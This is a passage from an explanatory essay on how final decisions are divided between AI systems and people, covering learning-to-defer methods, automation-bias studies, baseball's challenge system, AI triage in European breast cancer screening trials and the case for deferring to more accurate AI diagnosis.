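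But limiting the group's average risk does not protect everyone in the group. Suppose nine tenths of the closed cases have a risk of 1 in 30,000 and the rest have a risk of 1 in 500. The average is about 1 in 4,300, which is below the threshold, but a tenth of the patients have a risk six times the threshold.

A threshold can also look safer than it is if researchers choose it after seeing which exams showed cancer. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography* (2025) reports that radiologists could have skipped the 43.8% of past exams with the lowest AI scores without missing any cancers. But the researchers had set the threshold at the lowest score that any known cancer received, so it could not have missed any of them. Some future cancers may score lower, and the paper notes that the analysis has no clinical validation yet.

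More data can correct a miscalibrated probability, but it cannot settle what cost to assign to a missed cancer. That figure has to cover treatment, lost years of life and distress, and reasonable people could put it at 20,000 or at 1,000,000. At 20,000, the system could close cases with fifty times the risk allowed at 1,000,000.

### Training a system to hand cases over

The rule so far uses the same detection rate for every scan, but a radiologist may do much better than the system on some scans and worse on others. A method called learning to defer trains a system to predict, case by case, whether the person will do better. Madras and colleagues described the idea in 2018. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives a training method that is proven to reach the best division of cases, given enough data and a sufficiently flexible model.

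The method needs past cases with both the correct answer and the expert's answer. It adds "defer" to the system's possible outputs, so for each case the system divides a total of 1 among the diagnoses and "defer". Training reduces this quantity:

−log(share given to the correct answer) − [expert was right] × log(share given to "defer")

The bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. The first term always pushes the system towards the correct answer, while the second pushes it towards deferring, but only when the expert was right.

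For example, suppose that, given the system's inputs, a patient has an 80% chance of disease and the expert is right about 85% of such patients. A perfectly trained system would give 0.43 to "disease", 0.11 to "no disease" and 0.46 to "defer". These are the probabilities 0.80, 0.20 and 0.85 divided by their sum, so "defer" scores highest exactly when the expert is more likely to be right than the system.

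Even if the expert's advantage comes from contextual information, the system can learn from past cases which kinds of scan the expert reads well. Training both parts together also lets a small model use its limited capacity on the cases people find difficult rather than those they already get right. The basic version treats all mistakes as equally bad, but Mozannar and Sontag's framework can also weight mistakes differently and include a penalty for using the expert's time. With those additions, it becomes the expected-cost rule with a separate human accuracy for each kind of case.

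Some evidence from medicine supports the method. *MPD²-Router* (2026), which extends it to several experts, cites a 2023 study by Dvijotham and colleagues in which selective deferral improved accuracy and reduced workload in screening.

### Why deferral fails when people or cases change

A system that learns from past decisions which cases to give to people relies on those people continuing to perform as they did. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which the share of healthy women correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A standard system would give radiologists the same kinds of cases at both times.

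Mou and colleagues built a system that also uses the time and the expert's recent performance. On chest X-rays, it raised the average AUC of the person and system together from 0.79 to 0.84. But the radiologists were simulated, and the researchers exaggerated their fatigue to make the methods easier to compare. In a separate test on everyday photographs, most of the gain came from learning the usual pattern of decline, and recent results added little unless the person departed from that pattern. The system can track the expert's performance only on cases it hands over, so if it hands over few, it may not detect that a tired expert has recovered.

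People may also behave differently because the system has handed them the case. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians who treated patients described in written cases. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which can have several causes at once, each with its own treatment. The clinicians first worked without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to see all of a system's predictions, or to see the message "the model defers to you" in place of those that were probably wrong. The table covers only the diagnoses on which the system was probably wrong:

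| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The system's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

When the system hid its bad predictions, clinicians gave no more unneeded treatments than they had without AI, but they still missed more needed ones. They had confirmed beforehand that a hidden prediction did not mean the system had ruled out a disease. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may have read it that way anyway, or that the diagnoses shown may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians new to such tools and by 2 points among those who had used them, although the two groups also differed in age and profession.

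Deferral also changes the mix of cases that people see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, trained three kinds of deferring system on chest X-rays, of which only 3% showed a collapsed lung. When the systems handed over a tenth of all cases, that tenth included 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs.

To see how a lopsided mix affects people, the researchers asked 226 volunteers to sort 150 photographs of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Volunteers recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when these made up half of the set, but only 62% when they made up nine-tenths. They may have expected a more even mix and started doubting correct answers after a long run of the same one. The volunteers were not experts and got no feedback. Earlier research on airport and cancer screening also found the opposite problem, with people missing whatever was rare. A hospital would therefore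 have to measure its radiologists' accuracy on the cases they receive, because it may differ from their accuracy on an ordinary mix.

The system's estimate of its own accuracy can also be wrong when patients or equipment change. The pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise hospitals would probably have been just as confident at a new hospital, so it would have kept many cases it should have handed over to a person.

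### Separate roles or advice on every case

Many hospitals use AI as an assistant that gives the radiologist its opinion on each scan. In a July 2025 editorial in the journal *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for separate roles instead. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes their three models:

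- The AI system goes first, for example by summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist goes first, and the AI system drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The hospital allocates cases by difficulty, so that the AI system handles some alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

Only the third model divides the final say between people and machines. The Agarwal experiment supports it most directly, because a radiologist reading with the system's prediction gave the best result in only a few cases. Dividing the cases prevents radiologists from counting the same evidence twice. It should also encourage effort, since a radiologist who decides a case alone cannot rely on the machine's answer.

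However, a hospital that separates the roles loses the gains that can come from combining two opinions where people outperform the machine. The separation is also incomplete, because a radiologist who starts from an AI summary is already influenced by what the system selected as important, and the clinicians in Jabbour's study reacted even when the AI gave no output.

The editorial is a proposal, and RSNA reports that its authors want pilot programmes to test it. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* notes that Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company, which could benefit if hospitals let AI handle cases alone. Dividing cases between people and machines seems well justified for narrow tasks in which the machine is clearly better at one end of the scale. Having AI advise on every case makes more sense where people are the better judges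 and know how to use the advice.

### Machines that may clear but not accuse

Some proposals give the machine authority in one direction only. It may approve a benefit claim or clear a scan, but a person must make any refusal, accusation or diagnosis. RSNA gives the example of a system that clears normal scans and passes only abnormal ones to a radiologist.

One reason is that a wrongful refusal often does more harm than a wrongful approval. A family that loses its income suffers more than an agency that overpays by the same amount. The expected-cost rule accounts for this difference. In the screening example, the machine could send patients for more tests on its own above the upper threshold of 1.9%, because an unneeded recall costs only 500. If acting on a false alarm cost 50,000, as an unnecessary operation might, that threshold would rise to about 66%. The size of the harm is therefore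 a reason why machines should rarely order drastic action alone, but not a reason to stop them from ordering a harmless extra test.

In medicine, clearing a patient can be more dangerous than flagging one, because a doctor may examine only the patients the machine flags, as in diabetic eye screening.

Another argument is that people who are refused want reasons and a chance to reply, while those who get what they asked for seldom do. This is a good reason to leave refusals to people. But mistaken approvals draw few complaints, so an agency that lets a machine approve claims should have people check a random sample of its approvals.

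One-sided authority also works badly when there isn't enough for everyone. If a machine approves 50 applicants for 50 flats, it has refused everyone else on the list. Even without a shortage, the machine's approvals affect the people it does not approve. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants qualify for a benefit, and the machine correctly approves 800 of them. The official receives the other 200, of whom only half qualify, and may come to treat each applicant with suspicion. An eligible applicant with unusual paperwork may then face a harder hearing than before, even though the machine has refused nobody.

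### Baseball's right to challenge

An institution can let a person decide and give those affected a limited right to have a machine check the decision, rather than allocating cases in advance. Major League Baseball adopted this system in 2026. When a batter does not swing, an umpire judges whether the pitch passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate. A pitch that did is a strike, which counts against the batter, and any other is a ball, which counts in the batter's favour.

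Under the system MLB (2025) announced, the umpire still makes every call, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge it by immediately tapping their hat or helmet, without help from coaches or teammates. Twelve cameras track the pitch, and it is a strike if any part of the ball touched the strike zone. A challenge takes about 15 seconds. Each team starts with two challenges and keeps those it wins, so it runs out after two failed challenges. A team that has run out gets one more in each extra inning.

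The umpire's call stands unless someone challenges it, in which case the machine has the final say. Players challenged only 2.6% of calls in the first three weeks, according to CBS Sports' *How the ABS experiment has worked so far in the majors*. But a single challenge can matter a great deal. The Associated Press' *The Tigers, led by catcher Dillon Dingler, have been baseball’s best* (2026) describes a pitch to Atlanta's Ozzie Albies that was called a strike but had missed the zone by 1.1 inches. His successful challenge put him on first base and started an eight-run rally.

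KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* gives the figures for the whole regular season:

| Challenges | Share that overturned the call |
| --- | --- |
| All 10,557 | 54% |
| By catchers | 59% |
| By batters | 49% |
| By pitchers | 40% |
| In the first three innings | 61% |
| In the ninth inning | 40% |

Players chose which calls to dispute, so the 54% figure does not show how often umpires were wrong overall. Catchers crouch directly behind the plate and have the best view. Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more challenges in postseason, teams are challenging more overall* (2026) reports that batters have done better with their challenges in the playoffs than in the regular season, and that teams have challenged more often.

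Challenges succeed less often by the ninth inning because they are limited. Let *G* be the value of correcting a call and *V* the value of keeping a challenge for later. A player should challenge when the chance that the umpire was wrong exceeds *V*/(*G* + *V*). Early in the game, *V* is high, so players need to be fairly sure. By the ninth inning, a team may have no later use for a challenge, so it is worth trying even one that will probably fail.

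The limit discourages frivolous challenges, and players use their own knowledge to pick out the doubtful calls. But this works because players can see the pitch. If a machine wrongly clears a patient on the basis of a hidden pattern, the patient does not know there is anything to challenge. A right to challenge is more useful to a refused borrower, who knows about the refusal and may know facts that the bank's software lacked. The borrower would also need someone who can consider those facts, whereas baseball's cameras only have to measure where the ball went.

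### Who sets the threshold

The cameras can apply a strike zone only because someone has defined it. Baseball's zone is 17 inches wide and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. According to Baseball Savant's *ABS Dashboard*, the system measures the pitch at the middle of the plate rather than the front. Raising the top edge would turn some balls into strikes in every game. MLB's Joint Competition Committee, which approved the system, has a majority of team owners: six, alongside four players and one umpire. But the players' strong preference for challenges over fully automated calls was a key factor in the design. The zone's definition is public, so anyone can object to it.

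Companies often decide internally how to divide cases between people and machines. MIT CISR's *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, which draws on 30 interviews with executives at nine companies, recommends dividing decisions by how ambiguous and how risky they are. At One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company, leaders set the company's risk tolerance and ruled that it must never get a customer's price wrong. The company then used that rule to decide which customer interactions needed a person. The briefing also describes giving each AI agent a named owner who is accountable for it, which makes responsibility easier to trace. Customers also bear some of the risk, but they do not appear to have helped set the tolerance.

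Medical papers can present a threshold as a technical result when it also depends on a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026) describes a cut-off that "safely excluded" many pre-operative cases from routine review. Of the cases below the cut-off, 95.3% were truly negative, so about one in 21 was not. That may be acceptable if another check follows, but whether it is safe also depends on how much harm a miss would do. Statistical methods such as the one in *TRust* can show that a rate is below a given limit, but someone still has to set that limit.

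Whoever chooses the threshold has authority over every case the system sorts, including those that no person will see. In the screening example, suppose the hospital would pay only 20,000 of the cost of a missed disease and the patient would bear the other 80,000. If the hospital counts only its own costs, it will raise the threshold from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 600. If 100,000 patients a year fall between those thresholds, with an average risk of 1 in 1,000, the change would save the hospital and its patients about 2.5 million in readings and false alarms. But 75 diseases that radiologists would have found would go undetected, at a cost of 7.5 million, most of it to the patients.

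No radiologist would have overlooked anything on those 75 scans, so reviewing radiologists' decisions would not reveal the problem. A hospital could make the choice easier to dispute by publishing the threshold and how harmful it assumes a miss to be, and by giving patients a say in both.

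## How is the final say being divided in breast cancer screening?

European breast screening programmes now have to decide whether software may close some cases without a radiologist looking at the images. The first breast screening software certified to do this became available in September 2026. Radiologists can see most of the cancers that screening finds, so they could usually check the software by looking at the images themselves. People disagree about whether that is a good use of radiologists' time and who would notice if the software missed a cancer.

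### Two readers and a conference

In Europe, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, according to MedTech Dive, a trade news site. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe the German procedure in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two radiologists independently read four X-ray images of each woman. If neither finds anything suspicious, the case is closed. If either does, they discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. At the British centre studied in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a third reader settles disagreements instead.

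In the German system, two radiologists read each case, and both must agree before it is closed. The second reading doubles the work but catches some cancers that one reader misses. Even so, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites figures for 2011 to 2016 in which German screening found only about 70% of cancers.

### MASAI: software that decides how many people look

MASAI was the first randomised trial of AI in a mammography screening programme. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues in *The Lancet* in January 2026, reports the final results.

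In the AI group, software scored each exam from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas on the images. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. This reduced radiologists' reading by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

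A radiologist still read every exam, so the software never had the final say on whether a woman was clear. But it determined which exams a single radiologist could decide alone.

The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some grow quickly after the exam, some are missed by the radiologist, and others do not show on a mammogram, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. Interval cancers tend to be aggressive, so a good programme has few of them.

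| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported screening was not worse than double reading. To do so, they had to rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher with AI. They narrowly succeeded, since the results are compatible with anything from a 35% lower rate to an 18% higher one. Lund University emphasises in its announcement that the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers (82 against 93), but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

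The increase in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, but harder to interpret. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. That is 1.4 more, yet the AI group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. Finding either kind raises sensitivity. The panel considers the benefit genuine because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive but had not reached the lymph nodes.

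### PRAIM: what happens when radiologists choose

MASAI shows that one radiologist can safely replace two on many exams, but it can't show what would happen if no radiologist read them. PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, comes closer to showing that. It covered 463,094 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023, and 119 radiologists read the exams. Vara, a Berlin company, supplied the software and funded the study, and its chief technology officer co-wrote the paper.

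Vara's software tagged 57% of exams as "normal". For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, it displayed an alert only if the radiologist had read the exam and found nothing wrong. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The software showed no assessment of the remaining exams.

Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that in some women never become dangerous. The increase in invasive cancers found, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

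The radiologists decided for each exam whether to use Vara's viewer, and they could see the "normal" tag before they chose. Some read the tagged exams in Vara's viewer and then switched to their usual software, which had a better zoom and made notes easier to share with colleagues at the conference, for the rest. An exam counted as AI-supported if at least one of its readers used Vara's viewer, so the AI group had more of the easy exams.

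| | AI group | Comparison group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of exams tagged "normal" | 59.4% | 53.3% |
| Cancers found per 1,000, all exams | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, exams without the tag | 15.7 | 12.5 |
| Cancers found per 1,000, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |

The radiologists' choices therefore made the AI look less useful than it was. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this using the tag and which radiologists had read each exam. They gave the most weight to exams that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI. The correction more than doubled the difference between the groups.

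This is a reasonable method, but it can only correct for what was recorded. If a radiologist noticed something worrying on a scan and switched viewers because of it, the data would not show why. The researchers tested for leftover bias and found almost none, although the result was compatible with a bias of about 10% in either direction. PRAIM is good evidence that AI support did not reduce cancer detection in everyday use, but the size of the improvement is less certain.

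The alerts prompted radiologists to reconsider a decision but left the final say with them. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds after 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They rejected the other 1,156. Some of those rejections probably spared healthy women further tests, but others may have missed cancers too faint for a person to recognise. Eisemann and colleagues expected to learn more after two to three years of follow-up.

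### What a radiologist adds to a "normal" exam

Radiologists also read the exams that the software had tagged as normal. In 262,055 of these exams, they found 45 cancers, or about one in 5,800. In the earlier invented example, where a missed disease costs 100,000, that rate is slightly too low to justify even one reading per exam.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged exams. Screening with AI would still have found 16.7% more cancers than screening without it, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read everything. Recalls would have been 15% lower than without AI, and radiologists would have had 57% fewer exams to read.

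The extra cancers in these figures came from using AI on the exams that people still read, not from leaving the tagged exams unread. A programme could get that benefit while still reading every exam. Leaving the tagged exams unread saves time but misses a few cancers.

Leaving the tagged exams unread would save considerable time. Radiologists in the AI group spent an average of 39 seconds on each tagged exam and found one cancer in about 7,700 of them. If both readers take that long, they spend roughly 170 hours for each cancer they find, compared with less than two and a half hours on the other exams. Where radiologists are scarce, this is a strong argument for leaving the tagged exams unread, provided the programme uses the time it saves to help other patients.

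The normal tag itself may have made those readings less useful by leading radiologists to look less carefully. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 tagged exams in the AI group, compared with 2.3 in the comparison group. But these rates come from only 20 and 25 cancers, and radiologists sent about 5% of tagged exams to the conference in both groups, so the difference may have another cause.

PRAIM also could not count cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed, because those would appear only later, as interval cancers or at the next screening.

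A Spanish trial of 31,301 women tested a similar arrangement with different software, Transpara. In *Breast Imaging in Focus* (2026), the radiologist Manisha Bahl explains that the AI strategy treated exams scored 1 to 7, about 70% of the total, as normal without a radiologist's review. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The AI strategy found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under ordinary double reading, but raised recalls from 4.8% to 5.5%.

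The trial evaluated every exam under both strategies, so ordinary double reading could reveal cancers in the exams that the AI strategy left unread by radiologists. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (ScreenPoint Medical, 2026), published by Transpara's manufacturer, reports that the AI strategy missed 11 cancers. For ten of them, only one of the two radiologists in ordinary double reading had spotted the cancer, so these were probably hard to see. The company adds that Transpara is not certified for use without a radiologist.

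### A certificate to report exams unread

On 2 September 2026, Vara (2026) announced that its software had received European certification for autonomous triage in organised breast screening. The software can now report exams it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist must read every other exam. Vara says its software is the first breast AI certified for this.

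The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM did not test this arrangement. The software was also updated ten times during the study, and three of those updates replaced the AI models. The certifier, which Vara has not named, may have seen other evidence.

Vara says a monitoring system called ATMON made the certification possible. ATMON sets the cut-off at each site below which the software reports an exam as normal. It then tracks changes in the X-ray equipment, the system's condition and daily signs of performance. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, says it also tracks cancer detection and recall rates. If any of these moves outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every exam. Vara presents this as the continuous human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require.

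Monitoring each site separately makes sense because an AI system's performance can depend on the mammography machine. The University of St. Gallen reports that one commercial system performed very differently on three machines, and that adjusting the threshold for each machine only partly solved the problem. Software updates can also change how a system scores cases. In the study of different software versions, a newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. A programme that kept the same rule after such an update would sort cases differently.

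Monitoring should quickly detect a large change, such as a new X-ray machine that doubles the share of exams reported as normal. A gradual rise in missed cancers is much harder to detect. At PRAIM's rates, a site that screened 20,000 women a year would find about 124 cancers, only about two of them in exams tagged as normal. If the software deteriorated and missed six such cancers a year instead of two, the site's total would fall by four, but the total can easily vary by ten or more from year to year by chance.

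### Who holds which power

Under autonomous triage, the software has the final say that a woman needs no further tests, but several other parties influence what it decides.

| Party | What it can decide | Main limit on its power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | How the software works and how the monitoring system responds | Cannot require a programme to use it |
| Notified body | Whether the product meets the requirements for certification | Does not decide who adopts it |
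| Screening programme | Whether to adopt it, within national guidelines | Relies on the product and monitoring that the manufacturer supplies |
| Radiologist | How to judge the exams that still reach a person | Does not see the exams closed by the software |
| Woman screened | Whether to attend, and whether to see a doctor about symptoms | Has no direct say over the cut-off |

A notified body is an independent organisation that an EU country authorises to assess products before they are sold.

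*Autonomous AI for European Breast Screening*, on Vara's website, offers health authorities "configurable thresholds" and quarterly reviews of outcomes. According to Vara's September announcement, ATMON sets the cut-off, or operating point. Neither source explains who decides how many missed cancers are acceptable. If a programme accepts the manufacturer's setting, it has the formal authority but leaves much of the real authority to the company.

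Radiologists lose the most authority, because they cannot keep a case open if they never see the exam. The exams they do see may also have fewer human readers, since the new certificate requires only one. An earlier certificate allows Vara to act as an independent second reader, if national guidelines permit it. A programme that used both functions could leave some exams with no human reader and the rest with one.

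The women screened have the least influence. In PRAIM, the sites told them about the AI, but an ethics committee waived individual consent. A woman may not be able to tell that the process has changed, because the X-rays are taken in the usual way. Vara's announcement mentions no way for her to request a human reading.

### Who would notice a missed cancer?

If the software misses a cancer and nobody reads the mammogram, the woman herself may be the first to notice, when she finds a lump months later. Her doctors can then diagnose the cancer, but they may not know how the screening programme read her last mammogram.

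Someone has to connect the diagnosis with the screening record and look at the old images again. If a radiologist can see the cancer in them, a human reading might have caught it, although a cancer is easier to spot when the radiologist knows where it is. If the radiologist still cannot see it, a human reading would not have helped.

A slow-growing cancer may cause no symptoms before the next screening round, which in Germany comes two years later. The software may flag it then, and radiologists can compare the new images with the old ones. But if the software classifies the exam as normal again, the cancer could go unseen by a radiologist for another two years.

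Radiologists could look for missed cancers sooner by reading a random sample of the cleared exams, but at the rate found in PRAIM, they would have to read about 58,000 exams to find ten cancers.

Linking screening records to later cancer diagnoses would give a more complete answer, but it would take years. MASAI's final results came out more than three years after the last woman joined the trial. A programme that adopted autonomous triage now might not have comparable evidence about its own patients until about 2029, and the software could change several times before then.

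### Objections and adoption

Even researchers who favour leaving exams unread see unresolved problems. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the Spanish researchers called for more work on the legal and safety questions, and warned that the ethics needed careful thought if women were to trust screening. Radiology Business' *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%* reports that French radiologists who studied a milder step, using AI to reduce second readings, found a "small but measurable risk" of missed cancers and said the approach would need governance.

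TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist’s Review* (2026) suggests that patients may accept software that helps a doctor more readily than software that makes the decision. The claim is plausible, but the article cites no survey of patients. It also raises the question of how hospitals would take responsibility for the software's mistakes.

Supporters reply that human readers miss cancers too. According to ScreenPoint, the Spanish researchers argued that radiologists miss more cancers when they work without AI. That is a good reason to use AI, but not to stop having radiologists read some exams. Vara relies more on the shortage of radiologists, saying that about 97% of screening mammograms are normal and that programmes cannot keep having two people read every one.

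Muff compares autonomous triage to an autopilot, which handles long, stable stretches of a flight and leaves the difficult parts to the pilots. But pilots can watch the instruments while the autopilot flies. Radiologists would not see the exams that Vara's software closes, so they would depend on the monitoring system to alert them when they need to take over.

Adoption of autonomous triage will depend on national rules. In Germany, two independent doctors have so far had to read each mammogram, according to the medical site DocCheck, so autonomous triage would require a rule change. Vara itself said in September that it did not expect programmes to adopt autonomous triage "tomorrow". AI that works alongside radiologists is spreading sooner. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce it.

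## Why should a professional decide if the machine knows better?

Doctors, lawyers and other professionals usually make decisions for people who know less than they do. Their greater knowledge cannot justify this when an AI system knows more than they do. Other reasons might, but most of them support letting the patient or the hospital decide at least as strongly as they support letting the doctor decide.

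### When expertise becomes plentiful

The labour economist David Autor defines expertise as the knowledge or competence that a task requires. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (Autor, 2024), he argues that expertise earns higher pay only when it is both necessary and scarce. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both make quick decisions that prevent collisions. But controllers need years of training, and in 2022 their median pay in the United States was $132,250, compared with $33,380 for crossing guards.

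Computers made information abundant, but Autor points out that information is only an input to decisions. The power to decide became concentrated among highly educated professionals, who could now get the information they needed more easily. He thinks AI could reverse this by helping people with less training make some of the decisions now reserved for doctors and lawyers. He still expects expertise to be needed, because tools are of little use to people without the right training and can be dangerous in their hands.

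Autor's account explains what expertise is worth in wages, but not who has the right to decide. A crossing guard has no scarce skill, yet drivers must stop at the guard's signal because a crossing works best if everyone follows one person. Similarly, if AI made diagnosis cheap, doctors might earn less and still keep their formal authority. They would need a reason for keeping it other than the rarity of their knowledge.

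Susskind and Susskind (2018), in *The Future of the Professions*, argue that professionals have authority because nobody can know everything. Under what they call the grand bargain, society gives each profession the right, often exclusive, to provide certain services. In return, society trusts the profession to look after a body of knowledge and apply it for everyone else. They think the bargain is failing because most people cannot afford a first-rate professional.

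The Susskinds also reject the common defence that only people can exercise judgement. Clients ask for a professional's judgement because they are uncertain, so the Susskinds think what matters is whether a machine can handle uncertainty better than a person, and they believe it often can. Their argument is persuasive when the uncertainty is about facts. But a patient may know the odds of every outcome and still be unsure which risk to take, and a larger database does not obviously help with that.

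The Susskinds themselves ask whether some decisions, such as turning off life support, should be kept from machines even if machines could make them well. They also warn that technology companies could replace the professions as gatekeepers, leaving the public just as dependent as before.

### What the 2026 comparisons measured

The best-known evidence against professional authority comes from two studies published in *Science* in 2026. One tested MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which a language model plays several roles, like a panel of doctors discussing a case. The system starts with a short description of the patient, asks questions, orders tests and revises its list of possible diagnoses. According to *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, the system also estimates the cost of each further round of tests.

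In the other study, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024, the records of 76 emergency patients. The results below come from IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* and SAN's *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests*.

| Cases | Correct diagnoses by AI | Correct diagnoses by doctors |
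| --- | --- | --- |
| MAI-DxO: 304 difficult cases from a medical journal | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| MAI-DxO: 325 emergency patients admitted to hospital | 80.3% | 46.8% |
| o1: 76 emergency patients, on arrival | 67% | 50% and 55% (two doctors) |
| o1: the same patients, at admission | 81% | 70% and 79% |

The doctors in the Microsoft study were generalists and could consult reference materials. Without those materials, doctors got only 22% of the journal cases right, according to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026). Most of the system's accuracy came from the underlying language model. Infobae's *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (2026) reports that GPT-5 alone got 78.9% of the difficult cases right. Microsoft's panel of roles made testing cheaper in the difficult cases but made almost no difference to accuracy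 or cost in the emergency cases.

The test was also simpler than treating a patient. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) explains that the exchanges took place in writing, and a program could generate an answer when the patient's file did not contain one. The emergency cases included only patients who had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis and who did not go straight to intensive care. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13, so the unreviewed records probably contain mistakes too. Nobody measured whether the patients would have received safe treatment or recovered.

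In the Boston study, o1 correctly diagnosed about nine more patients on arrival than the better of the two doctors, but by admission it led by only one or two. The model worked from text alone. KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) quotes the researchers' warning that clinicians also rely on images, sounds and a patient's manner. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, thought the model would probably have done worse with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

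These studies also provide little evidence about patterns that people cannot perceive. In one Boston case, a patient with a blood clot in the lungs got worse, and the doctors suspected that the medication had failed. The model's output correctly pointed to lupus, an autoimmune disease. A doctor can check a suggestion like that by rereading the records and ordering a blood test.

Together, the studies are good evidence that AI systems can diagnose from written records better than many doctors, but much weaker evidence for letting a system treat patients alone. Microsoft plans a trial at Beth Israel in which patients will talk to its system directly.

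Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026) describes an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* arguing that it is quite possible that AI alone will provide better care than doctors who use AI, at least in some areas. Advisory Board (2026) summarises a similar argument, citing a study in which OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of difficult cases, compared with about 16% for 20 internal medicine doctors. If the same is true in clinics, doctors cannot justify having the final say over diagnosis by claiming to be more accurate.

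### The argument for deferring

In his influential normal justification thesis, the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if people would do what they have reason to do more successfully by following its instructions than by working things out for themselves. For example, hikers who want to get off a mountain in fog have a reason to obey an experienced guide, because they are more likely to reach safety that way.

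Raz also argued that an authority's instruction should replace the reasons it was meant to take into account. The guide has already considered how steep each path is, so a hiker who weighs the steepness alongside the guide's advice counts it twice. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski extended this idea from action to belief in 2012. On her view, if an authority is more likely than I am to find the truth, its judgement should replace my reasons for a belief.

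In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) uses the term "AI Preemptionism" for the view that people should replace their own judgment with that of a more reliable AI system, and sets out the track-record argument for it. Suppose a system answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 90% of patients and a doctor does so for 75%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 30% of patients, and the system will be right in three quarters of those cases. A doctor who always defers will be right 90% of the time. If she instead follows her own opinion in a third of the disagreements, chosen at random, she will be right 85% of the time.

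Lange nevertheless rejects the view. A system may have missed something the user knows, and its good record can make people assume that it has considered everything. People who get most of their information through AI systems may also struggle to notice when those systems are unreliable. And a doctor who lets an unexplained output replace her own reasoning has no reasons of her own for the diagnosis.

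He proposes that an AI output should be a contributory reason, meaning one that a person adds to their other reasons instead of putting it in their place. Users should still defer by default to a system with a clear advantage, but they should withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved reliable.
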